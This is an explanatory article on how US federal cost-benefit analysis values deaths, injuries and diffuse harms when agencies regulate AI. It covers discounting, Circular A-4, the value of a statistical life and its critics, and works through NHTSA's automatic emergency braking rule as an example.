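# How Cost-Benefit Analysis Values Lives and Diffuse Harms in AI Rules

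## What happens to a proposed rule in a cost-benefit analysis?

Cost-benefit analysis is a way of judging a policy by estimating its good and bad effects, expressing as many of them as possible in money, and comparing the totals. Governments have long used it for dams and roads, and in the United States it also shapes federal regulation. Before a federal agency issues a major rule, such as one on power plants, car brakes or medical software, it sets out the rule's expected costs, benefits and alternatives in a regulatory impact analysis. This analysis usually assigns a dollar value to any deaths the rule should prevent. Agency rules on artificial intelligence (AI) go through the same procedure, but it suits them poorly because many of the harms people fear from AI are either spread thinly over millions of people or very unlikely and very large.

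Executive Order 12866, which Bill Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* explains that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees this work and writes the guidance for it. Under the order, an agency must reasonably conclude that a rule's benefits justify its costs, but the dollar value of the benefits need not exceed that of the costs, because some of both are hard to measure. Where a statute sets a different test, the agency must follow the statute. The Clean Air Act, for instance, bars the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering cost when it sets national air-quality standards.

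### The steps of the analysis

Suppose an agency proposes a rule that every hospital must test AI software for reading medical scans before relying on it. The rule and all the numbers used here are hypothetical.

In the analysis, the agency first has to explain why hospitals, courts or state governments will not fix the problem on their own. Here the agency might say that a hospital cannot easily tell a good product from a bad one, and that a patient who gets a wrong reading may never learn that software had a part in it.

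The analyst next sets the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. Suppose a rule requires hospitals to test their software, and 3,000 of 5,000 hospitals already do. Only the other 2,000 would generate costs or benefits, so an agency that counts all 5,000 overstates both. The forecast also has to account for hospitals among the 2,000 that would have started testing next year anyway, and for improvements in the software itself. AI changes so fast that the forecast can be out of date before the rule takes effect.

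Then the agency compares alternatives. Under OMB's guidance, it should generally consider at least three: the option it prefers, a stricter one and a looser one. Comparing them can reveal a part of a rule that isn't worth its cost, even when the rule's total benefits exceed its total costs. Suppose a single test before first use costs $50 million and brings $200 million in benefits, while a test every year costs $150 million and brings $230 million. Yearly testing has net benefits of $80 million, but it costs $100 million more than the single test and adds only $30 million in benefits, so the single test is the better rule.

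Costs are usually easier to estimate than benefits. They include staff time, equipment and paperwork, as well as what people lose when a product becomes more expensive or arrives later. The agency excludes payments that only transfer money from one party to another, such as fees, and reports them separately.

Benefits are harder to value than costs, and the agency handles them in three ways. It monetises some, meaning it expresses them in money. A death avoided is counted at the value of a statistical life, the sum that many people together would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. The agency can count other benefits but not price them, such as the number of patients spared a frightening false alarm. It can only describe the rest, which would probably include patients' trust in their doctors. The guidance warns agencies against ignoring effects they cannot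 price, but only monetised effects enter the final net figure, which is the one newspapers and finance ministers quote. When an agency cannot estimate the most important benefit, it can use break-even analysis, which calculates how large that benefit must be for the rule to be worth its cost.

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) is a recent example. It accompanies an October 2026 proposal to loosen emission standards for some oil and gas wells, so lower compliance costs are the gain and extra pollution is the loss, the reverse of the usual case. To calculate the costs, EPA assigned equipment to well sites, estimated what each could emit, worked out which compliance activities each would need, priced those activities, and entered the result into a model of supply and demand. EPA reports the gain in dollars for the years 2027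 to 2050. It lists the extra emissions in a separate table, covers the health effects of ozone in a different chapter from the one that totals the economic gain, and describes in words provisions that it did not quantify.

### Discounting

Costs tend to come early and benefits late, so the analyst has to make amounts from different years comparable. People generally prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, and money available now can earn a return, so the analyst reduces each future amount by a yearly percentage called the discount rate.

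Take a rule, again an illustration, that costs $40 million today and should avoid ten deaths thirty years from now. At a round $13 million per statistical life, ten deaths come to $130 million. With a discount rate r, their value today is:

present value = $130 million ÷ (1 + r)³⁰

At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is worth about $54 million today and the rule passes. At 7 percent, it is worth about $17 million and the rule fails badly. Over a century, the choice of rate affects the result more than nearly anything else in the calculation. A dollar of benefit a hundred years away is worth about 14 cents today at 2 percent and about a tenth of a cent at 7 percent.

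### Review at the White House

A significant rule then goes, with its analysis, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within OMB. Rules that OIRA classes as economically significant, mainly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, get the fullest analysis. OIRA can review other rules too. The first entry in its *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated 19 July, is an Agriculture Department proposal on biotechnology products that was not classed as economically significant. OIRA had held it since 8 June.

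OIRA's staff read the draft, circulate it to other agencies and meet outsiders who request it. Petersen (2026), in *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations*, reported that the office issued guidance in July 2026 to make it easier for outsiders to be heard. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a draft, which it can extend, and it can send the rule back to the agency. If OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes the proposal, takes public comments, revises both the rule and the analysis, and sends the final version to OIRA for another review.

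No one can sue an agency for violating Executive Order 12866. But the cost-benefit analysis is part of the record that judges review when someone challenges the rule, and a serious flaw in it can help persuade them to strike down the rule.

### Which version of the guidance is in force

Circular A-4 is OMB's guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. It has had two main versions, and the 2003 version is in force. Bolten issued that version as OMB's director, after public comment and outside peer review (*OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"*, 2003). The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the replacement was to cover proposed rules from March 2024 and most final rules only from 1 January 2025. At the end of that month, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192 (Federal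 Register, 2025), which directs OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The order mainly set up a regulatory budget, which caps the total cost of an agency's new rules without regard to their benefits. There is no public sign of a revision since.

Four differences between the versions matter for AI.

| | 2003 version (in force) | 2023 version (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3 percent and 7 percent, both shown | 2 percent |
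| Whose gains and losses count | Those of people in the United States; the agency reports effects abroad separately | Effects abroad can enter the main analysis in some cases |
| Income | A dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it; the agency describes who gains and loses separately | Agencies may give a dollar more weight when it goes to or comes from poorer people |
| Effects on later generations | The usual two rates, with an optional extra run at a lower one | 2 percent, with lower rates for the distant future |

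The discount rate, in the first row, can decide a case by itself. The imagined rule above, which concerns ten deaths thirty years away, is worth about $72 million at 2 percent, roughly four times its value at 7 percent. Scope matters because an AI system released in California can be in use in Lagos the same afternoon, and under the 2003 circular analysts leave harm there out of the main total. Weighting by income matters wherever the people a system harms are poorer than the firms that would pay to fix it.

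Economists have not settled which version is better. The 7 percent rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital, which is a sensible rate to use if a rule's costs mostly displace investment. The 3 percent rate came from the real return on long-term government bonds in the decades before 2003. That return later fell, which is the main argument for 2 percent. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026), by one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, supports a revision in light of newer research, with caveats. Income weights drew more resistance because choosing them is partly a moral judgment and can determine whether a rule shows a net benefit or a net cost.

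### Which AI measures go through it

Executive Order 12866 applies to agency rules, meaning statements of general application that an agency intends to have the force of law. If the Department of Health and Human Services sets binding requirements for medical AI, it has to do the analysis. Independent agencies, whose heads presidents traditionally could not dismiss at will, were exempt from OIRA review until February 2025, when Executive Order 14215 extended review to them, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. Several of these agencies are important for AI, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

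Congress does not have to weigh the benefits of an AI bill against its costs. The Congressional Budget Office estimates only the bill's effect on the federal budget and the cost of larger mandates. If the statute then orders an agency to write rules, the cost-benefit analysis comes after Congress has settled much of what an analyst would want to compare. In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission prepares impact assessments for its own major legislative proposals, including the one that became the AI Act. California, like the federal government, requires analysis of regulations rather than statutes, and its agencies must prepare a standardized regulatory impact assessment for any regulation whose economic impact exceeds $50 million in a year.

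Voluntary schemes also escape cost-benefit analysis, including the most important recent federal measure on advanced AI. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and particularly their usefulness for hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered". Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure operators. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

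No agency has to publish a cost-benefit analysis, because no rule compels anyone. Even a compulsory version might have been exempt, since Executive Order 12866 excludes rules on military and foreign affairs functions. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still provides much of the material for an analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the government's standards institute access to major new models before and after release, so an analyst could count only what the AI order adds to that baseline. The benefit might be that agencies find vulnerabilities earlier, unless big developers decline to take part or 30 days proves too short. One cost is that a government store of sensitive model details would itself attract attackers. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes instead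 that federally funded research centres assess the tests, so that the NSA's director no longer both sets the standard and applies it. The paper acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and money, but judges the cost manageable. That may well be true, but an impact analysis would have had to quantify it.

The framework's secrecy makes outside analysis even harder. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers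 and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, developers face something close to a binding rule, and nobody has had to publish an estimate of its costs to them or its benefits.

Technology executives signed a separate accord on AI in late September (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Like a voluntary framework, an accord among companies is not an agency rule. The executive order in Compton's headline made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, so newer federal documents may use that name instead.

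## Where does the dollar value of a life saved come from?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) often decides whether a safety rule passes. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, noted that cuts in the risk of death had lately supplied most of the benefits of major US rules. Viscusi is an economist at Vanderbilt University whose work agencies have drawn on since the 1980s. The VSL starts from what people pay, or say they would pay, to make their own deaths a little less likely:

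VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, on average one of them will die of it, though nobody knows who. If each would pay $1,300 to remove the hazard, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $1,300 ÷ (1/10,000), or $13 million, which is also the total the group would pay. The VSL scales what people would pay for a small reduction in risk up to one expected death, and is not the amount any of them would accept in exchange for certain death.

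The amount people will pay to remove a risk is roughly proportional to the risk when it is small. Someone who would pay $1,300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death should be willing to pay about $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk. This proportionality breaks down for very large risks, since few people could raise $6.5 million to escape a 50% chance of death.

### What dangerous jobs pay

Most American estimates come from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one is more dangerous, the dangerous one should pay more, and the extra pay shows what workers want in return for the extra risk. Economists look for it with a regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors on one outcome. In simple form:

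annual pay = a + b × risk of death at work + c × other traits of worker and job + error

Here b is the VSL. If b is $13 million, one more death a year per 10,000 workers goes with $1,300 more in annual pay. Most studies use the logarithm of pay, which turns b into a percentage, and then multiply by average pay to convert it to dollars. The premiums are usually modest. The average American worker has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying on the job each year, so at the $9 million VSL that Viscusi gave in 2015, the extra pay is $360 a year. Employers occasionally state the premium explicitly, as the Philadelphia Zoo did when it paid elephant handlers an extra $1,000 a year.

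Dangerous jobs are often also dirty, loud or far from home. If the data omit these traits, b includes pay for discomfort as well as danger. But b can also be too low, because people who can command high pay tend to use some of that advantage to get safer work, so the raw figures may show the riskiest jobs paying least. Economists can avoid part of this problem by following the same people from job to job. Viscusi and two colleagues did so and found similar VSLs for workers who moved to riskier jobs and workers who moved to safer ones, as the theory predicts.

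The regression also works only if workers know their risks and have some choice of job. If roofers underestimate the danger or have no other offers, they will accept less extra pay for it, and the estimate of b will be too low.

For decades, poor risk data caused problems because early studies gave every worker in an industry the same rough fatality rate. Journals were also more likely to publish large, clear-cut results than small or negative ones. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi judged that studies using the older data may overstate the VSL by 70 to 80 percent. Viscusi wants agencies to rely only on studies that use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a federal count that confirms each workplace death from several records. Viscusi's corrected estimates in 2015 were close to the values agencies were using, so official figures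 are not necessarily overstated by that much.

Even a perfect regression would describe only working-age adults and, mostly, sudden accidents, but agencies apply the result to retirees with heart disease and to children. This looks safe for road deaths, because Viscusi and a co-author found values for them close to those for other fatal accidents at work. A death that follows a missed tumour or months of bad advice from a chatbot is much less like a workplace accident.

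### What people say they would pay

Researchers can instead survey people, describing a small risk and a way to reduce it, then asking whether they would pay a given sum. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which makes the VSL $10 million.

Surveys can cover children, old people and slow diseases, which wage data can't. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and most people struggle to judge tiny probabilities. Respondents often offer about the same sum to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk as to remove one five times larger, so the two answers imply VSLs that differ nearly fivefold. Viscusi thinks selective publication distorts survey values for deaths too much for them to be used, and would reserve surveys for illnesses that have no counterpart in workplace accidents. British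 officials have instead relied on surveys, because wage studies there gave unstable estimates.

### The figures now in use

Three US agencies publish the figures that analysts most often use. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists its values by year, now up to 2025. Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives the current figures for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the Environmental Protection Agency posts its current figure on its website. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, converted all three agencies' figures to 2022 dollars in the Federal Register (2024).

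| Agency | Current figure | In 2022 dollars | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | $14.2 million (2025) | $12.5 million | Wage studies only |
| HHS | $14.1 million (2026, in 2025 dollars) | $12.3 million | Mostly wage studies, with some surveys |
| EPA | $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update for each rule | $11.0 million | 26 studies, 21 of them on wages |

The three agencies reviewed the research at different times and by different criteria, so they relied on different sets of studies, but they arrived at similar figures. All three figures rest mainly on wage studies, so a weakness in that method would affect them all. To reflect uncertainty, HHS gives a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million per life saved. A rule expected to prevent ten deaths in 2026 would therefore be valued at $66 million to $215 million, and that range doesn't include uncertainty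 about how many deaths the rule will prevent.

The figures also rise every year. HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) adjusts the VSL for inflation and for growth in real income, on the reasoning that people pay more for safety as they get richer. HHS began with $9.0 million in 2013, and the two adjustments have since added about 55 percent. For future years, HHS assumes the VSL will grow 1.117 percent a year faster than inflation, reaching $15.6 million by 2035.

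Growth in the VSL offsets some of the discounting. The example in Section 1 was a $40 million rule that avoids ten deaths thirty years from now, valued at a flat $130 million. If the VSL grows at HHS's rate, that value rises to about $181 million before discounting. At a 3 percent discount rate, it is worth about $75 million today instead of $54 million. At 7 percent, it is worth about $24 million instead of $17 million, still less than the rule's $40 million cost.

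In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells officials to discount effects on life and health at 1.5 percent a year instead of the standard 3.5 percent, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. The HHS method has a similar effect, since raising the VSL by 1.1 percent a year and then discounting at 3 percent is nearly the same as discounting a constant value at 1.9 percent.

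The starting values differ much more between countries. The UK government's version, called the value of a prevented fatality, has been roughly £2 million in recent years, a fraction of the American figure. Lower British incomes explain only some of the gap, and most of the rest comes from using surveys instead of wage data. Viscusi and Masterman, who adjusted American evidence for each country's income, put Norway's VSL above $16 million in 2017. A European country's value can be well above or well below the American one, depending on which method its officials choose.

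### Whose life counts for how much

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so applying the theory strictly would mean using a separate VSL for each person, with higher values for rich people. US agencies refuse to do this. EPA, for example, tells its analysts to use one value whatever the age or income of the people at risk.

Using a single average value of a statistical life (VSL) favours poorer people as long as someone else pays for the rule, but it can hurt them when they pay for it themselves. Viscusi reports that the average is 1.9 times the VSL of a worker at the tenth percentile of earnings, if the VSL rises in step with income, as the Department of Transportation assumes. Suppose a rule removes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for everyone and adds $1,000 to what each person spends in a year. At an average VSL of $13 million, the protection is worth $1,300 per person, so the rule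 passes. The low-paid worker, whose VSL is about $6.8 million, would have paid about $680 for it and ends up about $320 worse off by their own reckoning. Broughel's *Rethinking the Value of Life* (2020) makes this objection, which is a good one wherever a rule raises the price of something that poor households buy.

The refusal to vary the VSL applies only within the United States. In its 2022 work on the cost of carbon emissions, EPA used the American VSL for deaths in the United States and adjusted the value for income elsewhere, so a death in a poor country counted for less. The study that put Norway's VSL above $16 million put Ethiopia's at around $100,000. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, accept that the VSL varies with income and ask analysts to show separately who gains and who pays.

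Age has caused the most political trouble. In the early 2000s, EPA tested a 37 percent lower VSL for people over 65 in its analysis of the Clear Skies air-pollution plan, based on British survey research. Critics called it a "senior death discount" and the agency dropped it. Wage evidence gave little support for so large a cut. It shows the VSL rising until about age 40 and then tapering off, and Viscusi's estimates give a 65-year-old a higher VSL than an 18-year-old.

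In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission voted three to two to approve guidance that kept the HHS value of $13 million for adults and set $26 million for children. The doubling came from a review of five publications, which found that parents would pay between 1.2 and 2.9 times as much to reduce a risk to their child as to reduce the same risk to themselves. The commission argued that a uniform value understates the benefit of rules that mainly protect children, and that Congress had told it to give children special priority. It acknowledged that there were few good studies and that they measured what parents want, not what children want. It also considered valuing the years of life lost, which would have made an infant's death count about 1.6 times as much as an average adult's, but rejected this partly because it would have required forecasts of deaths at every age.

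The commissioners disagreed openly about the change. Commissioner Richard Trumka wrote in a statement published by CPSC (2024) that it would "make it easier for us to pass rules to protect kids". The two dissenters, Feldman and Dziak (2024), called the change economically questionable in *Joint Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* and warned that it put future rules at risk in court.

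The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2026). It said that no other agency doubled the value for minors, and it now accepted that White House guidance applied to it, as Executive Order 14215 requires of independent agencies. The doubling rested on four surveys, two of them from outside the United States, and none concerned deaths from consumer products. The value would fall by half on a person's eighteenth birthday, and the guidance had not defined where childhood ends. A court had recently struck down the commission's window-cord rule partly because of mistakes in its cost-benefit analysis, and using an untested multiplier risked more such losses. The doubling also made the agency look as if it were inflating benefits to get the rules it wanted. The notice describes the higher value as a sensitivity test, a check on how far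 an assumption changes the result, although the 2024 guidance used it in the main estimate.

Most of these criticisms are fair, and four surveys are weak evidence for doubling the value for children. But using one value for everyone assumes that the right ratio of child to adult values is exactly 1, and every estimate in the 2024 review was higher, although the lowest, 1.2, was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The commission had handled the question better in two 2022 rules, on window cords and on dressers that tip over. It used one value for everyone in the main estimate and also reported the result with a higher value for children. An agency writing a rule on AI companions for teenagers could still do that.

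The value can also depend on the cause of death, since many people fear cancer more than a sudden accident. When Viscusi reviewed the practice in 2015, EPA had a provisional premium of 50 percent for cancer deaths, and Britain doubled the value. Viscusi and two colleagues found a premium of about 21 percent.

### Counting years instead of deaths

The VSL puts the same value on preventing the death of a healthy 30-year-old and of someone with months to live. Analysts who find that unreasonable can use the value of a statistical life year (VSLY). HHS calculates it by dividing the VSL by the discounted remaining life expectancy of an average 40-year-old. At a 3 percent discount rate, 40.7 remaining years become 23.1, so a VSL of $14.1 million gives a VSLY of about $611,000. At 7 percent, they become 13.7, and the VSLY rises to $1,030,000. A higher discount rate normally makes future benefits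 worth less, but here it makes each year worth more because it divides the same VSL among fewer discounted years.

Viscusi has since tried to estimate the value of a statistical life year (VSLY) from pay data without first calculating a VSL. According to the abstract, posted by Solum (2026) in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, this direct method gives $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3 percent discount rate when the risk data are fatality rates by industry and occupation. Using age-adjusted fatality rates gives somewhat lower values, as does the older method of dividing a VSL. Discounting at 10 percent more than doubles the VSLY. The HHS figure is near the bottom of Viscusi's range, so the new estimates don't change current practice much.

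Whether an agency values lives or life years can matter more than any disagreement over how much either is worth. Suppose software that reads medical scans misses a tumour, and an 85-year-old patient dies a year earlier as a result. Using HHS's figures, preventing that error is worth $14.1 million by the value of a statistical life (VSL) but $611,000 by the value of a statistical life year (VSLY). Viscusi would use the VSLY only for very short extensions of life. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission knew of no regulator that used it in a main estimate, though HHS had used it in sensitivity tests.

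One reason for caution is that the VSLY treats every year of life as equally valuable at every age. If that were true, the VSL would fall steadily from youth onwards, but the wage data don't show that pattern. The UK government has faced the same difficulty in deriving its life-year value from its value of a prevented fatality. A British proposal, *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements*, would derive the values of a life, a life year and a year in good health from gains in life expectancy, so that the three are at least consistent.

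### Illness and injury

Far more people fall ill or get hurt than die, and analysts have several ways to value those harms. The easiest is the cost-of-illness method, which adds up medical bills and lost earnings. It uses data that governments already collect, but it leaves out pain, fear and the other reasons people want to avoid illness. The calculated loss would therefore be zero for someone who misses no work and gets free treatment.

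A better measure is what people would pay to avoid the illness, but good surveys exist for only a few conditions. Many analysts therefore use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines how long an illness lasts with how bad it is. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, so a year in a state that people rate at 0.7 loses 0.3 QALYs. HHS values a QALY much as it values a life year, dividing the VSL by the QALYs that a 40-year-old can still expect, which gives $726,000 at a 3 percent discount rate.

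In an example with invented costs, a person has six months of depression, which lowers their quality of life by 0.3 on the QALY scale. Treatment costs $4,000 and they lose $6,000 in pay, so the cost of illness is $10,000. The lost health is half a year × 0.3, or 0.15 QALYs, worth about $109,000 at the HHS value. That value is only a proxy for what this person would pay to avoid the episode, but it is about eleven times the cost of illness.

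A gap of about that size once determined whether a rule was approved. In 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed that employers tell workers about the dangerous chemicals they handle. OSHA considered the lives at stake too sacred to price, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical expenses of the workers who would otherwise die, and called the total the "cost of death". The rule's costs then exceeded its benefits, and OIRA rejected it. OSHA appealed to Vice President George H. W. Bush, and the government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute. He put the VSL at $3 million, roughly ten times OSHA's figure. That change alone made the benefits exceed the costs, even under the White House's other assumptions, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

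Viscusi would drop QALYs from regulatory analysis. He argues that agencies value deaths without counting the years lost, so they should not count years for everything else. The QALY scale also rates a month in a given state of bad health the same whether that state lasts one month or ten years. Disability groups object that extending the life of someone with a lasting impairment yields fewer QALYs than extending the life of someone without one.

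### Objections to the whole approach

Many people recoil from putting a price on life. EPA responds that it prices small changes in risk, and in 2010 it proposed replacing the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) with "value of mortality risk reduction". Broughel, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, calls this distinction semantics, because when an agency expects a rule to save two people, it multiplies the VSL by two, and two actual people live. He has a point about the arithmetic, but the agency has to decide before anyone knows who those two are, and everyone at risk can reasonably ask how much protection they would want at that price.

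Broughel's deeper objection is to using consumers' willingness to pay to guide policy at all. His example is a dying billionaire with no heirs who would spend a whole fortune on a few more hours of life support. By the logic of willingness to pay, the government should be ready to spend billions on those hours. But the billionaire gives up almost nothing by spending the money, while society could use it to save hundreds of other people. Broughel thinks ordinary consumption has a milder form of the same flaw, because people value their own spending more highly than society should, and investment would leave everyone richer and safer later.

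The billionaire example is the weaker objection. Agencies use a population average, not any rich person's bid, and a life-year value would put a few hours of life at a few hundred dollars. The objection about investment is more serious, but the 7 percent discount rate already partly accounts for it.

Broughel also finds a paradox in the timing. If $1 million saves two lives now and $2 million would save four, it seems better to invest the first million until it doubles, and then to keep waiting forever. Economists answer that discounting removes the reason to wait, but Broughel replies that this is true only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate of the VSL. Current HHS figures meet that condition, with a discount rate of 3 percent and VSL growth of 1.117 percent. His argument about people not yet born is stronger, because they have no part in today's labour market. Their absence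 is a reason to count their interests and perhaps to discount less, but neither change requires giving up willingness to pay.

Broughel would replace the VSL with a much smaller number, the productive capital a person adds to the economy. He cites an estimate of $421,000 for the average American's "human capital," about a twentieth of the VSL. He considers even lost earnings generally an upper limit on the loss, since an employer can often replace a worker who dies. The value can be negative for retirees, because they consume more than they produce. Most of the benefits of EPA's air rules would disappear under this measure, because old people bear most of the harm from fine-particle pollution.

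Broughel admits that this method leaves out the non-financial parts of life. He replies that enjoyment is fleeting but the products of work last, as with the Brooklyn Bridge, which people still cross long after its builders died. But people value the bridge because it gets them somewhere they want to be. A method that can count a pensioner's death as a saving fails to account for what wealth is for. Broughel also makes a more modest proposal, that agencies report results under other measures alongside the VSL. This would do no harm and would show readers how much the results depend on the VSL.

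Defenders of the VSL often point to the volume of research. Resources' *Ignoring the Benefits of Air Pollution Regulations Will Lead to Worse Policy* cites hundreds of studies and scrutiny by EPA's science advisers. That responds to doubts about the measurements, but Broughel says explicitly that he objects to the theory. He also suspects that agencies like the VSL because a high number makes expensive rules easier to justify. Viscusi partly agrees, writing that a tenfold rise in benefits "no doubt had substantial political appeal". An administration that wants fewer rules has the opposite incentive, and in 2026 EPA stopped monetising the health benefits of cutting two major air pollutants, a decision that Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes.

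## What does the calculation look like when the deaths can be counted?

One US rule on an automated system, the requirement for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in new cars, has a nearly complete cost-benefit calculation behind it. AEB uses cameras, radar and software to detect an imminent crash, then brakes if the driver hasn't, or brakes harder if the driver has braked too gently. In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require AEB in all new passenger vehicles. The department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), announced the rule in April 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) contains the rule's text and reasoning.

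In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard, and by 2022 about 90 percent of new light vehicles had some form of it. But the promise covered only low speeds, and the vast majority of deaths occur in crashes above 25 mph. In track tests under the new standard, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and must avoid pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight.

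NHTSA also had to explain why the market alone would not put automatic braking in enough cars. Publishing safety ratings had brought two earlier technologies, stability control and rear visibility, to only about 70 percent of vehicles. Buyers also have less reason to pay for pedestrian braking, because it protects someone else.

### From crashes to deaths avoided

NHTSA started from crashes on record. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, and 6,272 pedestrians died in motor vehicle crashes of all kinds. The agency then dropped the crashes that AEB could not have affected. It kept rear-end crashes only if they involved two light vehicles and the striking one was going straight ahead at under 90 mph. It kept pedestrian crashes only if the front of a single light vehicle, travelling straight, hit someone. Averaged over 2016 to 2019, that left 394 deaths and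 142,611 injuries a year in rear-end crashes, and 2,642 deaths and 17,689 injuries among pedestrians. (A table in the same notice has 2,508 pedestrian deaths, a gap too small to affect the result.)

The share of those deaths that the rule would prevent is harder to establish. Using crash records, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, estimates that cars with AEB have 50 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes and that pedestrian AEB cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. Those figures compare AEB with no AEB, whereas NHTSA's baseline for costs is a fleet in which every new light vehicle already has AEB that meets no particular standard.

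NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent 124 of the rear-end deaths, or 31 percent, and 238 of the pedestrian deaths, or 9 percent. The pedestrian share is low likely in part because the standard requires pedestrian braking to work only up to 45 mph, and nearly half of the pedestrians killed in head-on collisions with light vehicles die on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or more.

The total is 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries avoided over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles. NHTSA also presents this as a yearly figure, but that is accurate only once nearly every car on the road meets the standard, which would take well over a decade from the deadline.

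### Putting money on them

The Federal Register notice gives a value in 2020 dollars for each kind of outcome. The value for minor injuries in this table is the agency's total minus the other values.

| Outcome | Number avoided | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 362 | $11.94 million | $4.32 billion |
| Critical injuries | 24 | $6.41 million | $0.15 billion |
| Severe injuries | 94 | $3.83 million | $0.36 billion |
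| Serious injuries | 689 | $2.17 million | $1.50 billion |
| Moderate injuries | 2,976 | $505,000 | $1.50 billion |
| Minor injuries | 20,538 | about $66,000 | about $1.36 billion |
| All | | | $9.19 billion |

The value per death is slightly above the department's VSL of $11.6 million, most likely because it adds direct costs of a fatal crash such as emergency services. Preventing deaths accounts for less than half of the benefits, so counting only deaths would have left out $4.9 billion.

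The benefits arrive over the years that the cars are in use, so NHTSA multiplied the total by 0.8285 at a 3 percent discount rate and by 0.6721 at 7 percent. That leaves $7.61 billion or $6.18 billion. These factors are about the same as if the whole benefit came six years after the sale. Moving from 3 to 7 percent therefore reduces the value by only about a fifth here, compared with more than two thirds in Section 1's example of deaths avoided thirty years from now.

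NHTSA estimated annual costs of $282 million for better software in every new light vehicle and $72 million for an extra radar in the 5 percent that would need one. Americans buy roughly 16 million new light vehicles a year, so the total of $354 million comes to about $22 per vehicle. Most buyers would pay about $18 for the software, and the 5 percent whose vehicles need the radar would pay about $90 more.

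Subtracting costs from discounted benefits gives a net benefit of $7.26 billion at a 3 percent discount rate and $5.82 billion at 7 percent. Benefits are about 21 times costs at the lower rate and 17 times at the higher one.

NHTSA also reports the result as a cost per "equivalent life saved". This method converts injuries into fractions of a death according to their dollar values, so a moderate injury counts as about 4 percent of a death. Each equivalent life costs between $550,000 and $680,000 to save, compared with a VSL of $11.6 million. The rule would easily pass at any VSL that a US agency uses. It would fail at a value near the $421,000 of "human capital" that Broughel prefers, if injuries kept the same weight relative to deaths.

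NHTSA's estimate leaves out one benefit and one cost. The rear-end crashes that NHTSA kept in its count also damage about 1.69 million vehicles a year without hurting anyone, and the $9.19 billion excludes the savings from avoiding those repairs. The cost total covers only software and hardware, so it doesn't include crashes that happen when a car brakes for no reason. False braking would have to cancel about 94 percent of the safety gain for the rule to fail the cost-benefit test at a 7 percent discount rate.

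### The looser rules that NHTSA rejected

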